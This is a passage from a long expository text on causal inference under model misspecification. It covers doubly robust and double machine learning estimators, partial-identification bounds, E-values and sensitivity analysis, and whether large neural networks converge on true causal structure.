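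The safest case is when the analyst knows the propensity scores, as in a randomised trial or when a computer assigns treatments by a recorded rule. The outcome model can then be badly wrong without causing bias. Rawat (2026) simulated this case in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Each person's chance of treatment depended on two recorded characteristics, and the task was to estimate the average outcome under a new rule for whom to treat. The true average was about 2.28. The treatment helped some people more than others, but the misspecified outcome model assumed the same effect for everyone.

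With 1,000 people per dataset, the misspecified outcome model alone had a bias of −0.072, while the doubly robust estimator had a bias of 0.002. The doubly robust estimator also had a smaller typical error in a single dataset (0.076 compared with 0.093). With a correct outcome model, it did slightly worse than the model alone (0.065 compared with 0.056). Rawat used the true propensity scores throughout, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when those are wrong.

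### Machine learning for both models

Analysts usually have to estimate the propensity scores as well as the outcomes. Machine-learning methods can fit complicated relationships without a formula chosen in advance, but their error might shrink only in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of people. The sampling error of a simple average shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 people, these are 0.1 and 0.01. An estimate that relies on one flexible model can inherit its error of 0.1. The error of a doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the two models' errors, and 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01, no larger than the sampling error. Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, explain that if both models' errors shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4), ordinary confidence intervals are often valid.

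In 2018, the economist Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues turned this idea into a general recipe called double machine learning. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation*, set it out for a treatment that has the same effect β on everyone:

Y = βT + μ(X) + noise

One learner estimates π(X), the expected treatment given X, and another estimates μ(X), the part of the outcome that depends on X. The estimate of β is then

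sum of (Y − μ̂(X))(T − π̂(X)) / sum of T(T − π̂(X))

The factor T − π̂(X) is the part of the treatment that the recorded characteristics didn't predict.

Suppose the hospital in the drug example, where the true effect was +1, had recorded severity. Then μ is −4U and π, the expected dose, is 0.5U. Machine-learning methods often shrink their estimates towards zero to avoid overfitting, so suppose they return −3.6U and 0.45U, each 10% too close to zero. If the analyst subtracts −3.6U from each patient's health and fits a line to the dose, the estimated effect is 0.80, while the double machine learning formula gives 0.97. Statisticians call this insensitivity to small errors in the two models Neyman orthogonality.

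Overfitting can remove this protection. An outcome model flexible enough to memorise every treated person's outcome has no prediction errors on those people, so the correction in AIPW is zero and the estimate relies on the outcome model alone. Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst splits the data in half, fits both models on one half and applies the formula to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results.

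Targeted maximum likelihood, which Mark van der Laan and Daniel Rubin introduced in 2006, corrects the outcome model itself. One version adds a multiple of 1/π̂(X) to every prediction, choosing the multiple that makes the predictions best fit the treated people's outcomes. In the example with two groups, suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts 18 for both, but the propensity scores are right, so that 1/π is 5 in the first group and 1.25 in the second. The best-fitting multiple is −0.96, which changes the predictions to 13.2 and 16.8. The true values are 10 and 20, so both predictions are still wrong, but their average is the correct 15. The method can also keep estimates within possible limits. If the outcome is yes or no, an analyst can make the adjustment on a scale that keeps every prediction between 0 and 1, whereas simple weighting can produce an estimated proportion above 1.

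The same correction can improve predictions about individual cases. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) describes call workers at a child-abuse hotline who decide which reports to investigate. A risk score could help them, but it has to rely on administrative records because the software can't analyse the call in real time. Developers usually train such a score on past cases that received the decision in question, using only the information that will be available when the score is used.

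Training a risk score only on families who got no help can seriously underestimate the risk of doing nothing. Suppose that half of the families with a certain record had alarming calls. Without help, 40% of those families and 10% of the others would come to harm, or 25% overall. If workers helped 80% of the families with alarming calls and 20% of the others, only 16% of the families who got no help would come to harm, and the score would predict a risk of 16%. Coston and colleagues instead use the recorded calls to fit an outcome model and propensity scores, calculate the AIPW expression for each past case, and train the final score to predict it from the administrative records. They prove that the score's error is at most roughly the error of an ideal method that is given what would have happened to every family without help, plus a product of the errors in the outcome model and the propensity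 scores.

### When both models are slightly wrong

The guarantee of double robustness holds only when at least one of the two models is right. Kang and Schafer tested estimators with two models that were both close but wrong. They simulated a survey, based loosely on a real study of dieting and weight among high-school students, in which half of the people answered. The true average was 210, but the average among those who answered was 200.

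Both the answers and the chance of answering depended on four normally distributed variables. The analyst saw only distorted versions, such as an exponential of one variable and a cube involving two. A linear model for the answers still looked good. In one sample it explained 81% of the variance, and plots of its errors showed little sign of trouble. The right and wrong models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9, both for the answers and for the chance of answering.

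With 1,000 people and at least one correct model, AIPW had root-mean-square errors below 2. With both models wrong, its error was 157, while the wrong linear regression alone had an error of 1.7. A few very bad estimates account for most of the 157, but AIPW's median error was also worse, at 5.3 compared with the regression's 1.2. Kang and Schafer concluded that, at least in some settings, using two wrong models is no better than using one.

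In *Comment*, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) replied that extreme weights had caused the failure, and that Robins and other researchers had warned about such weights years earlier. When they repeated the simulation, the AIPW estimate of the average was −2,213 in one sample. One person in that sample had a true probability of answering of about 1 in 39, but the fitted probability was 1 in 17,068. In the formula for the error at x, this fitted probability multiplies the outcome model's mistake by about −440.

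They also argued that the simulated data happened to suit linear regression, because a line fitted to the people who answered also worked for those who didn't. To show this, they kept the same population but swapped the two groups, so that the analyst saw only the answers that had been missing. These are the root-mean-square errors with both models wrong and 1,000 people:

| Method | Original simulation | Groups swapped |
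|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Inverse-probability weighting alone | 204 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 84 | 3.4 |
| Regression with inverse-probability weights | 3.3 | 3.1 |

AIPW's error in the original simulation is 84 here instead of 157 because it depends heavily on a few samples. Linear regression went from best to worst, and weighting alone went from worst to best. The method in the last row, which is also doubly robust, fits the regression with a weight of 1/π̂ on each person and then averages its predictions. It was never the best or the worst.

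Neither group of researchers claims that a doubly robust estimator must beat a simpler one when both models are wrong, and both groups consider extreme weights dangerous. Analysts can check for such weights before trusting an estimate, so this problem is easier to notice than a hidden confounder. They may then estimate the average only for people whose chance of treatment isn't tiny, as Imbens and Xu did when they trimmed the job-training data, but that changes the quantity they are estimating.

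Robins and colleagues also suggest fitting several outcome models and several propensity models, then calculating the estimate for every pair. A correct propensity model should give about the same estimate with every outcome model, and likewise for a correct outcome model paired with different propensity models. A model whose estimates vary widely across pairings is therefore suspect. This tests the models on the quantity of interest, which an ordinary check of fit does not do, but it can lack power, and a wrong model can pass it.

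An estimator can also be consistent if any one of many models is right. Such estimators exist for any number of models, Robins and colleagues report, but they often converge more slowly and so have wider confidence intervals. Robins and colleagues regard the extra width as a fairer measure of what the analyst knows. When they wrote, nobody had tested these estimators, even in simulations.

### Is there a better estimator?

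Balakrishnan and colleagues asked how accurate any method could be if all it had was fresh data and two fitted models of unknown structure. Let r and s be the largest mean squared errors that the models might have. For a quantity closely related to the average effect, they proved that no estimator can guarantee a mean squared error below about

r × s + 1/n

up to a constant factor, and that a simple doubly robust estimator achieves this. Jin and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation*, proved the corresponding result for the average effect itself, and Jin and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Lower Bounds for General Linear Functional Estimation*, extended the theory to a broader class of estimands.

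The proofs construct possible truths that are all close enough to the fitted models but have different effects, and show that no method can reliably distinguish them using n observations. An analyst who knows more can sometimes do better. For example, some estimators also remove part of the product error, but this is guaranteed only if the true relationships are smooth enough.

How well double machine learning performs also depends on the distribution of the treatment. *It's Hard to Be Normal* (2025) proves that, in the model with a constant effect β, double machine learning has the best possible rate of convergence if the unpredictable part of the treatment is normally distributed, or if the treatment is yes or no. If the unpredictable part has some other distribution and is independent of X, double machine learning is always suboptimal.

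Gu (2025), in *Open Problem*, questioned whether the earlier results had settled the matter, and Gu and colleagues (2026) found an improvement. The earlier proofs take the fitted models as given, but in practice an analyst also chooses how to fit them. Gu and colleagues split the outcome learner's error into two parts. The approximation error, a, is the distance between the truth and the best function the learner could choose. The stochastic error, b, comes from having limited data. If no learner can estimate the treatment model well, double machine learning's usual error bound is about a + b, plus sampling error. Their new estimator, which doesn't use a treatment model, reduces this to a + b². If a is 0.01 and b is 0.1, the bound falls from 0.11 to 0.02, ignoring constants. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in that situation.

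Their result changes which outcome model an analyst should choose. A more flexible learner has a smaller a and a larger b. Predictions are best when the two are about equal, but the effect estimate is best when a is about equal to b², which requires a more flexible learner. So the outcome model that predicts best isn't the one that gives the best causal estimate, even when the data include every confounder. This may partly explain why better predictions of who would buy didn't reliably improve the Facebook estimates.

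Confidence intervals can be wrong even when the estimate is consistent. Suppose the outcome model stays wrong however much data the analyst collects, while a flexible propensity model gradually improves. The product of their errors goes to zero, so the estimate is consistent, but that product may shrink more slowly than the standard error. An ordinary interval will then be too narrow. *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (2024) develops an estimator whose intervals can remain valid when only one of the two models is consistent, though it requires some smoothness assumptions.

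### Hidden confounders and latent variables

A hidden confounder makes both models wrong at once. Suppose nobody recorded which of the two groups each person belonged to. The treated people's average outcome is 18 and half of the population is treated, so the best possible models predict a constant outcome of 18 and a constant treatment probability of 0.5. These are the two wrong models in the table, and the estimate is 18 instead of 15. But both models now describe the recorded data perfectly, so cross-fitting, more data and better learners will all lead to 18, and trying other pairs of models will not reveal a problem.

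With the hospital's actual records, which leave out severity, double machine learning likewise gives −1. Jin and Syrgkanis state that their results cover only the case in which the data include all potential confounders. Double machine learning was one of the methods that greatly overestimated the effects of Facebook ads. An analyst who suspects a hidden confounder may have to report a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate.

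Noisy measurements of the confounder sometimes help. Suppose two nurses each rated the severity of every patient's illness, with independent errors as large as the variation in severity itself. The drug's true effect is +1, but adjusting for one nurse's ratings moves the estimate only from −1 to −0.14. Comparing the two sets of ratings shows how noisy they are, and an estimator that uses both sets recovers the true effect. If the nurses discussed their patients and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the same estimator would give 0.2.

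Rawat describes the general version, called proximal causal inference. It needs one proxy connected with the treatment and another connected with the outcome, and the two must be related only through the hidden confounder. Andrew Bennett and Nathan Kallus developed a doubly robust form of it for sequences of decisions. In tests on simulated sepsis patients whose diabetes was only partly recorded, it ranked treatment policies correctly in 82% to 100% of the cases in which ordinary methods failed. In real data, however, an analyst can rarely be sure that the proxies meet the conditions.

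Most latent variables have no doubly robust estimator. AIPW corrects the outcome model using the prediction errors for people whose outcomes are recorded. Nobody's utility for a cold drink is recorded, so there are no errors to use. In the formula, the chance π of observing the hidden value is zero for everyone, which makes the weight 1/π infinite. AIPW is even less suited to estimating the efficiency of O'Hagan's machine or the number of cell types in a tissue, because these aren't averages of something that each person or cell has.

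The method can be used if someone can measure the latent variable for a random sample. In the earlier example of three diagnostic tests that shared their mistakes, the model underestimated how many people had the disease. Suppose researchers gave a gold-standard test to a randomly chosen tenth of the people. They would know that every propensity score was 0.1 and could use AIPW to correct the model's estimate. The corrected estimate would be right on average however badly the model had misjudged the tests. A better model would make it more precise, so the researchers would need fewer gold-standard tests to reach the same accuracy.

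## Bounds and sensitivity analysis

If nobody can measure the hidden quantity, even in a sample, an analyst can still determine which answers the data rule out. The remaining answers form a range whose width depends on how much the analyst assumes.

### The range without assumptions

Suppose that 40% of eligible people enrol in a job-training programme, and that 70% of them find work, compared with 50% of the others. If everyone had enrolled, the share finding work would have been

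0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × q₁

where q₁ is the share of non-participants who would have found work with the training. Nobody observed q₁, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0.28 and 0.88. If nobody had enrolled, the share would have been 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × q₀, where q₀ is the share of participants who would have found work anyway. That total lies between 0.30 and 0.70. The average effect of the programme is therefore between 0.28 − 0.70 = −0.42 and 0.88 − 0.30 = +0.58.

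The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. In general, let p be the share of people treated, a the success rate among them, and b the success rate among everyone else. The average effect lies between

−[p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b] and pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

The lower limit can't be positive and the upper limit can't be negative, so the range always includes zero and the data can't determine the effect's sign. The width of the range is the sum of the two bracketed quantities, p + (1 − p), which is 1. That is half the width of the range without any data, which runs from −1 to +1. More data of the same kind would only make the estimates of the two limits more precise. For an unbounded outcome, like health in the hospital example, the range is infinite.

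Adding an assumption narrows the range. Suppose participants are more motivated than other people, and so at least as likely to find work, whether or not they get the training. Then q₁ is at most 0.7 and q₀ is at least 0.5, which lowers the upper limit from 0.58 to 0.20. If we also assume that the training harms nobody's chances of finding work, the effect is between 0 and 0.20. The lower limit of 0 comes from that assumption, and only the upper limit depends on the data.

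An analyst can also relax an assumption gradually. If there were no unmeasured confounding, q₁ would be 0.7, q₀ would be 0.5, and the effect would be 0.20. If q₁ and q₀ could each differ from these values by up to d, the effect could be anywhere within d of 0.20, so the programme helps on average if d is below 0.20. *An application of the Causal Roadmap in two safety monitoring case studies* uses the term "causal gap" for the distance between an adjusted estimate and the true effect. In its example, a gap of 2.7 percentage points would be enough to negate the finding.

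Bounds can differ a lot between sets of assumptions that all seem reasonable. *Bounding the average causal effect in Mendelian randomisation studies* uses genetic variants as instruments to study whether drinking in pregnancy affects attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in children. The bounds vary substantially with the choice of variants.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

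In the 1950s, cigarette smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how strong such a trait would have to be. Suppose smoking has no effect, and the trait raises the risk of cancer from r₀ to r₁. If a share f₁ of smokers and f₀ of non-smokers have the trait, the ratio of their risks is

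(f₁r₁ + (1 − f₁)r₀) / (f₀r₁ + (1 − f₀)r₀)

If f₁ is the share of smokers with the trait and f₀ the share of non-smokers with it, the ratio of cancer rates that the trait alone could produce can't be greater than f₁/f₀, and it equals f₁/f₀ only if nobody without the trait gets cancer. To explain a ratio of nine, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If more than one in nine non-smokers had it, it couldn't explain the whole ratio even if every smoker had it. Such a trait could still have existed, but nobody could name one.

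VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a number that researchers could report for any study. Let u be the largest ratio between the risks of the outcome at any two levels of the hidden confounder. Let v be the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common in the treated group than in the untreated group. Confounding can then inflate a risk ratio by a factor of at most

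B = uv/(u + v − 1)

As u becomes very large, B approaches v, which gives Cornfield's condition. The E-value is the strength that u and v would both need in order to explain the whole observed risk ratio, RR. Setting both to E and B to RR gives E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0, and so

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, E is 2 + √2, or 3.41. VanderWeele and Ding apply the formula to studies of breastfeeding. The table shows the risks for babies who were not breastfed, or for mothers who did not breastfeed, relative to those who were or did:

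| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | E-value | E-value for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant death from respiratory infection | 3.9 (1.8 to 8.7) | 7.26 | 3.0 |
| Ovarian cancer in the mother | 2.0 (1.25 to 3.3) | 3.41 | 1.8 |
| Childhood leukaemia | 1.25 (1.10 to 1.41) | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The association with leukaemia has a smaller p-value (below 0.001) than the one with ovarian cancer (0.006), but a much weaker confounder could explain it. A p-value measures whether chance could have produced an association, and it depends heavily on the study's size.

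The study of respiratory deaths did not adjust for mothers' smoking. If smoking raised the risk of death fourfold and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, B would be 8/5, or 1.6. Dividing the observed risk ratio of 3.9 by 1.6 leaves a risk ratio of at least 2.4, so under these assumptions smoking could not explain all of the association.

### Are E-values misleading?

The main criticism of the E-value is that it is calculated from the risk ratio alone, without information about which confounders a study missed. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, tested the E-value on the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They compared the rates of psychiatric diagnoses between patients who had used certain anti-inflammatory painkillers and those who had not, and treated 14 recorded characteristics as the complete set of confounders.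 Adjusting for all 14 gave a risk ratio of 1.15, while adjusting for none gave 1.24, a bias of about 7%.

The E-value for a risk ratio of 1.24 is 1.79, but the true values of u and v for the 14 confounders together were 261 and 9.93. Anyone who thought the missing confounders were unlikely to be stronger than 1.79 would have been badly wrong. Using their true strengths in the formula would also have been misleading, because it shows that the real risk ratio might be as low as 0.13, when the actual bias was small. This happens because the formula compares the most extreme combinations of characteristics, however few patients have them.

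Researchers seem to find modest E-values reassuring. Sjölander and Greenland cite a review of 516 E-values in 87 papers. The median E-value was 1.82 where the papers' authors thought confounding was unlikely to affect the result, and 1.88 where they thought it was likely.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) had already replied to similar criticism in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*. They say there is no universal cut-off for a large E-value. They ask researchers to name the confounders they may have missed, report the E-value for the confidence limit, and compare it with the strength of the characteristics they recorded. If several important confounders are missing, they consider the data probably unsuitable for the question. They also point out that many researchers do no sensitivity analysis. In a comparison group of 69 papers, 52 did not discuss unmeasured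 confounding.

Sjölander and Greenland accept the E-value as a quick check on a single known confounder, but doubt that many studies have left out only one. Their example supports using it this way, but not as a summary of everything a study has left out.

### Relaxing the assumed distribution of tastes

A structural model's forecast may depend on the distribution assumed for an unrecorded variable, such as shoppers' tastes. Economists often choose this distribution because it makes the calculations easy. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, point out that the choice can affect the forecast twice, first when economists estimate the model and again when they use it to predict the effect of a policy.

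Christensen and Connault's method keeps the rest of the model and considers every distribution within a chosen distance of the assumed one, measured by KL divergence or something similar. It discards the distributions that can't reproduce the recorded averages, then finds the smallest and largest forecasts among the rest. There are infinitely many distributions, but they show that the search reduces to a much smaller optimisation problem that a computer can solve.

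The shop selling hot and cold drinks provides a simple example. Half of the purchases were cold drinks, and the fitted model predicted that a price rise would reduce this to 27%, when the true figure was 40%. The model's formula is equivalent to assuming that the extra value of a cold drink varies between purchases according to a bell-shaped logistic distribution centred on zero. Shoppers buy a cold drink when this value is above 0, or above 1 after the price rise. Keeping the centre at its fitted value and varying only the shape of the distribution gives these forecasts:

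| Largest KL divergence allowed | Cold drinks after the price rise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 22% to 32% |
| 0.1 | 11% to 42% |
| No limit | 0% to 50% |

The range includes the true figure of 40% only if the analyst allows a divergence of at least 0.08. But under all of these distributions, half of purchases at the old price are cold drinks, so the analyst can't tell from the records how much divergence to allow. Data on sales at a second price would help the analyst decide.

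*Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (Li, 2026) calculates bounds without starting from a particular distribution. In a model of two firms deciding whether to enter a market, for example, an economist could assume only that each firm makes its best response to the other, and that the unrecorded part of its profit averages zero and is uncorrelated with its recorded characteristics. The economist then doesn't have to choose a divergence, but still has to defend these assumptions.

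### Choosing an estimate when the model may be wrong

Sometimes a researcher needs a single estimate and wants to limit the damage if the model is wrong. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* proposes a way to choose one. Let Q be the distribution of the data that the model implies when the estimand has its true value, and let P be the actual distribution. Andrews and colleagues judge an estimator by the largest value, over all possible estimands and distributions P, of

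expected loss under P − λ × KL divergence of P from Q

where the loss measures how bad an error is. A large λ expresses confidence in the model, because even small departures from it carry a heavy penalty. A small λ makes the researcher prepare for larger departures. The criterion also provides a guarantee, since the expected loss is never more than this largest value plus λ times the actual divergence.

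The theory keeps λ fixed as the sample grows, so it mainly concerns errors about as large as the sampling noise. The divergence is for the whole dataset, which for independent observations is n times the divergence per observation. If the data are normal with variance 1 and their mean is off by m, the divergence is nm²/2. An error of 0.2 with 100 observations then has the same penalty as an error of 0.02 with 10,000, because both are two standard errors.

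In the hospital example, by contrast, setting the effect to its true value of +1 makes the straight-line model's total divergence from the records grow from 134 for 1,000 patients to 134,000 for a million.

If the loss is squared error and the researcher has no reason to trust one part of the model more than another, the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate is the best choice in large samples. Allowing for misspecification in this way changes the size of the error the researcher should expect, but not the estimate.

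The best estimate can change if the researcher trusts part of the model more than the rest. Suppose two teams each run half of a trial, and the researcher is confident that only one of them followed the plan. If the researcher trusts both the expected value and the variance of that team's averages, the best estimate lies between the pooled result and the trusted team's result. The trusted team's result has twice the variance of the pooled result. The paper's formula gives the trusted team's result about 6% of the weight if λ is ten times the pooled result's variance, 37% if λ is twice that variance, and 78% if λ is half of it.

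Economists who distrust a model often estimate it by matching only a few averages instead of using its full likelihood. Andrews and colleagues find that this is unlikely to be the best choice unless the economist is extremely worried that the model is misspecified.

A researcher who can't decide on λ could keep the pooled estimate when the two results differ by no more than some threshold. If they differ by more, the researcher would move the pooled estimate by the excess. When one estimate has twice the variance of the other, a rule like this has, for any λ, a penalised worst-case loss at most about 50% above the minimum. The researcher still has to decide which team to trust.

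### How wrong might the model be?

With all of these methods, the analyst still has to judge how wrong the model could be, by choosing a plausible strength for a confounder, a limit on d, a KL divergence or a value of λ. O'Hagan likewise had to choose a prior for the missing friction. According to Kaido's *Discussion*, a central question in research on misspecification is how far to widen a model.

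Data can sometimes show that a model is wrong by at least a certain amount. If the two teams' results differ by far more than chance would allow, at least one of them probably departed from the plan. But similar results don't rule out a mistake that both teams made.

Analysts can use the data to set a benchmark for hidden confounding, but it may be too low. They can use the error in a placebo test, but one comparison group in LaLonde's study passed such a test and still gave a badly wrong estimate. They can also use the strength of the recorded confounders, but in some of the Facebook campaigns the missing confounders would have had to be stronger than the recorded ones to explain the error.

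Information from outside the study can be more useful. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* explains that analysts need it whenever the observed data alone aren't enough for an unbiased estimate. A survey could measure how many mothers smoke in each feeding group, and other research could estimate how much smoking raises a baby's risk of death. Analysts could use both results to bound how much of the association smoking could explain, but not to account for a confounder that nobody had thought of.

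## Whether more data and scale lead learned models to the true structure

The analysts in earlier examples chose a formula, such as a straight line, and their answers depended on it. A neural network's results depend less on such a choice, because with enough weights (adjustable numbers) the network can approximate almost any relationship between the quantities in its training data. Many AI researchers hope that large networks trained on enough data will learn the processes that produced the data, as well as predict accurately.

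### The convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for this view. It argues that neural networks with different designs and training data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", for three reasons. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Second, if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to find it. Third, deep networks tend to fit their data in simple ways, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with size. If the laws of nature are simple too, the simplest fit may be close to the truth.

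Huh and colleagues compared networks by their representations, the lists of numbers that networks compute from inputs such as photos. For each input, they found which other inputs had the most similar representations in each of two networks, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks overlapped more with one another. Language models that predicted text better also overlapped more with vision models, when the language models were given captions and the vision models the matching pictures. But the overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

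Other researchers dispute how to measure convergence. A similarity score can rise with a network's size for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. For example, if researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the best match, larger networks offer more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. After the correction, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), overall similarity largely stopped growing with size, but agreement about nearest neighbours kept growing. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the growth in overall similarity because of how it treats the best match between layers, so it remains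 unclear whether overall similarity grows with size.

It is also unclear what the networks are converging to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on the endpoint. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that accepting the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlations for a genuine representation of the world.

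Huh and colleagues do prove convergence for an idealised world. A sequence of events happens, and each network sees one kind of record of them, such as photos or captions. It learns to tell pairs of records made close together in time from random pairs. The similarity it assigns to records a and b then converges, apart from a constant, to

log [P(a and b close together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This number is the same for both kinds of record if each event has its own photo and its own caption, and the proof depends on that one-to-one match. Hospital records lack this match because patients with different severities of illness can have the same dose and the same health. The formula also gives the same value if a and b are swapped, so it can't show which of two events caused the other.

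### What flexibility leaves unsolved

A flexible network can remove statistical misspecification. For example, a network trained on points from the curve y = x² would follow the bend that a straight line misses, at least within the range of its data. But networks of any size trained on the hospital's records would all converge on the same slope of −1 as the straight line, even though the drug's true effect is +1.

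*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which even unlimited, noiseless data can't identify a law. An object circles a fixed centre at distance r = 1. Its acceleration towards the centre might be 1/r², as with gravity, or r, as with a spring. The two are equal at r = 1, so both laws produce the same circle with the same timing forever.

An experimenter could find out which law is right by releasing the object from rest at distance 2, where gravity gives an acceleration of 1/4 and the spring gives 2. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted distances differ by about 0.14. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten releases would identify the right law about 98.5% of the time.

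Yuan and Liu prove that, under some technical conditions, a learner can recover a law to any accuracy if and only if, for any two candidate laws, the apparatus allows an experiment in which they give different results. Even then, for a broad class of laws with d input dimensions, the budget for experiments has to grow in proportion to ε^(−(d+4)/2) to reach an expected squared error of ε. For an object moving in a plane, d is 4 (two for position and two for velocity), so halving the squared error takes 16 times the budget.

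### Hidden variables that data can't separate

Independent component analysis is a method for recovering hidden variables from observed mixtures of them, assuming the hidden variables are independent. It works if the mixing is linear and at most one hidden variable is normally distributed. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that if the mixing can be nonlinear, there are infinitely many solutions.

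Suppose that each image in a collection shows a disc, and that its size s₁ and brightness s₂ are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Let g₁ and g₂ be the same quantities on a standard normal scale, where 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes 1. Now define

h₁ = (g₁ + g₂)/√2

h₂ = (g₁ − g₂)/√2

These are also independent standard normal variables. Converting them back to the original scale gives t₁ and t₂, which are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, just like size and brightness. A network could use t₁ and t₂ as its hidden variables and generate the same images with the same frequencies. But neither variable is size or brightness. If a disc starts in the middle of both ranges, raising t₁ from 0.5 to 0.84 raises both its size and brightness from 0.5 to 0.76.

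In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that "disentanglement", the attempt to learn separate factors of variation without labels, requires assumptions about both the models and the data, according to Yuan and Liu's summary. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

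Extra information can restore identification. Suppose a second batch of images has the same spread of sizes but only half the spread of brightness, measured on the normal scale. Size and brightness are still independent, but h₁ and h₂ now have a correlation of 0.6, so a method that looks for variables independent in both batches would reject t₁ and t₂. Hyvärinen and others later proved that, with enough differences of this kind and some conditions on the mixing, a method can recover each hidden variable up to a change of scale. The method still needs each image's batch label, and the hidden variables must be independent in each batch. If larger discs tended to be brighter, the method could find the wrong variables in both batches.

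### Does compression favour true causes?

A model that assigns probability p to an observation can encode it in about log₂(1/p) bits, so better predictions mean shorter codes. Some researchers therefore expect training to favour true causes, because a single mechanism can give a short description of many observations.

With data from one hospital, this argument favours the wrong answer. The straight-line model needs three numbers: the variance of the dose, the slope, and the residual variance. The true system needs five: the effects of severity on dose, severity on health and dose on health, plus two noise variances. Both fit the records equally well, so the two extra numbers only make the description longer. With 1,000 patients, each adds roughly five bits by a standard approximation.

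Records from several hospitals can reverse this. Suppose the hospitals treat similar patients with the same drug, but their doctors respond to severity differently. Fitting a separate line to each hospital takes three numbers per hospital. Describing the true system takes two per hospital, for how its doctors choose doses, plus three shared by all of them. With four or more hospitals, the true system is the shorter description. This is a good reason to expect more of networks trained on varied data than of those trained on one source. But the advantage depends on the drug and the illness behaving the same way everywhere, and training still has to find the shorter description.

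In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours correct statements over false ones. The models were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on 5,000 maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For each problem, Krestnikov added up the probability that a model gave to the correct solution and to every error that could have been generated, then measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a 50% share.

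When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million weights, gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. The three smaller models gave it less than 50%, partly because they spread probability over answers they had never seen. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of every size gave the correct solution between 43% and 49%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

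Larger models, with 418 million to 3.1 billion weights, assigned the correct solution about 55% to 57% of the probability when the wrong answers were random errors, and about 50% when they followed a consistent false rule. The correct solution's share fell to about 43% to 45% when the wrong answer depended in a learnable way on a digit in the problem, though the correct solution was still more probable than the specific wrong answer in the training data.

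The first version of the study, from March 2026, presented its results as evidence that compression favours truth, but the revised version withdraws this claim. The usual test compares the correct solution with one wrong solution. If half the solutions in the data are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten errors, a model that copies these frequencies will give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%. It will therefore rate the correct solution as more likely in every comparison, even though it has no preference for truth. On this test, the model with 86 million weights preferred the correct solution 87% of the time.

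One kind of consistent error, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, did lose some probability, so consistency doesn't fully explain the results. The corpora were also small and artificial. Still, a confounded correlation resembles a consistent false rule more than random errors, because it appears in every batch of records from the same source.

### What a robust agent must know

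Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent needs causal knowledge to perform well under enough different conditions. Their agent observes some facts and makes a decision that doesn't affect its environment, such as a diagnosis. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for instance by curing a disease, and tells the agent what they did. Suppose the agent would still make the best decision after every intervention on any variable, or any random mixture of them. In almost all environments, an observer could then use the agent's decisions alone to work out the causal graph, with its probabilities, for everything that affects the agent's success.

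The proof relies on the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose that 20% of people have a cough, and that an agent earns one point for each correct guess about whether a person has one. An experimenter leaves each person alone with probability q and otherwise gives them a cough. The chance of a cough is then 1 − 0.8q, so the best guess changes from "cough" to "no cough" when q rises above 0.625. An observer who sees the agent switch at that point can calculate the original 20%.

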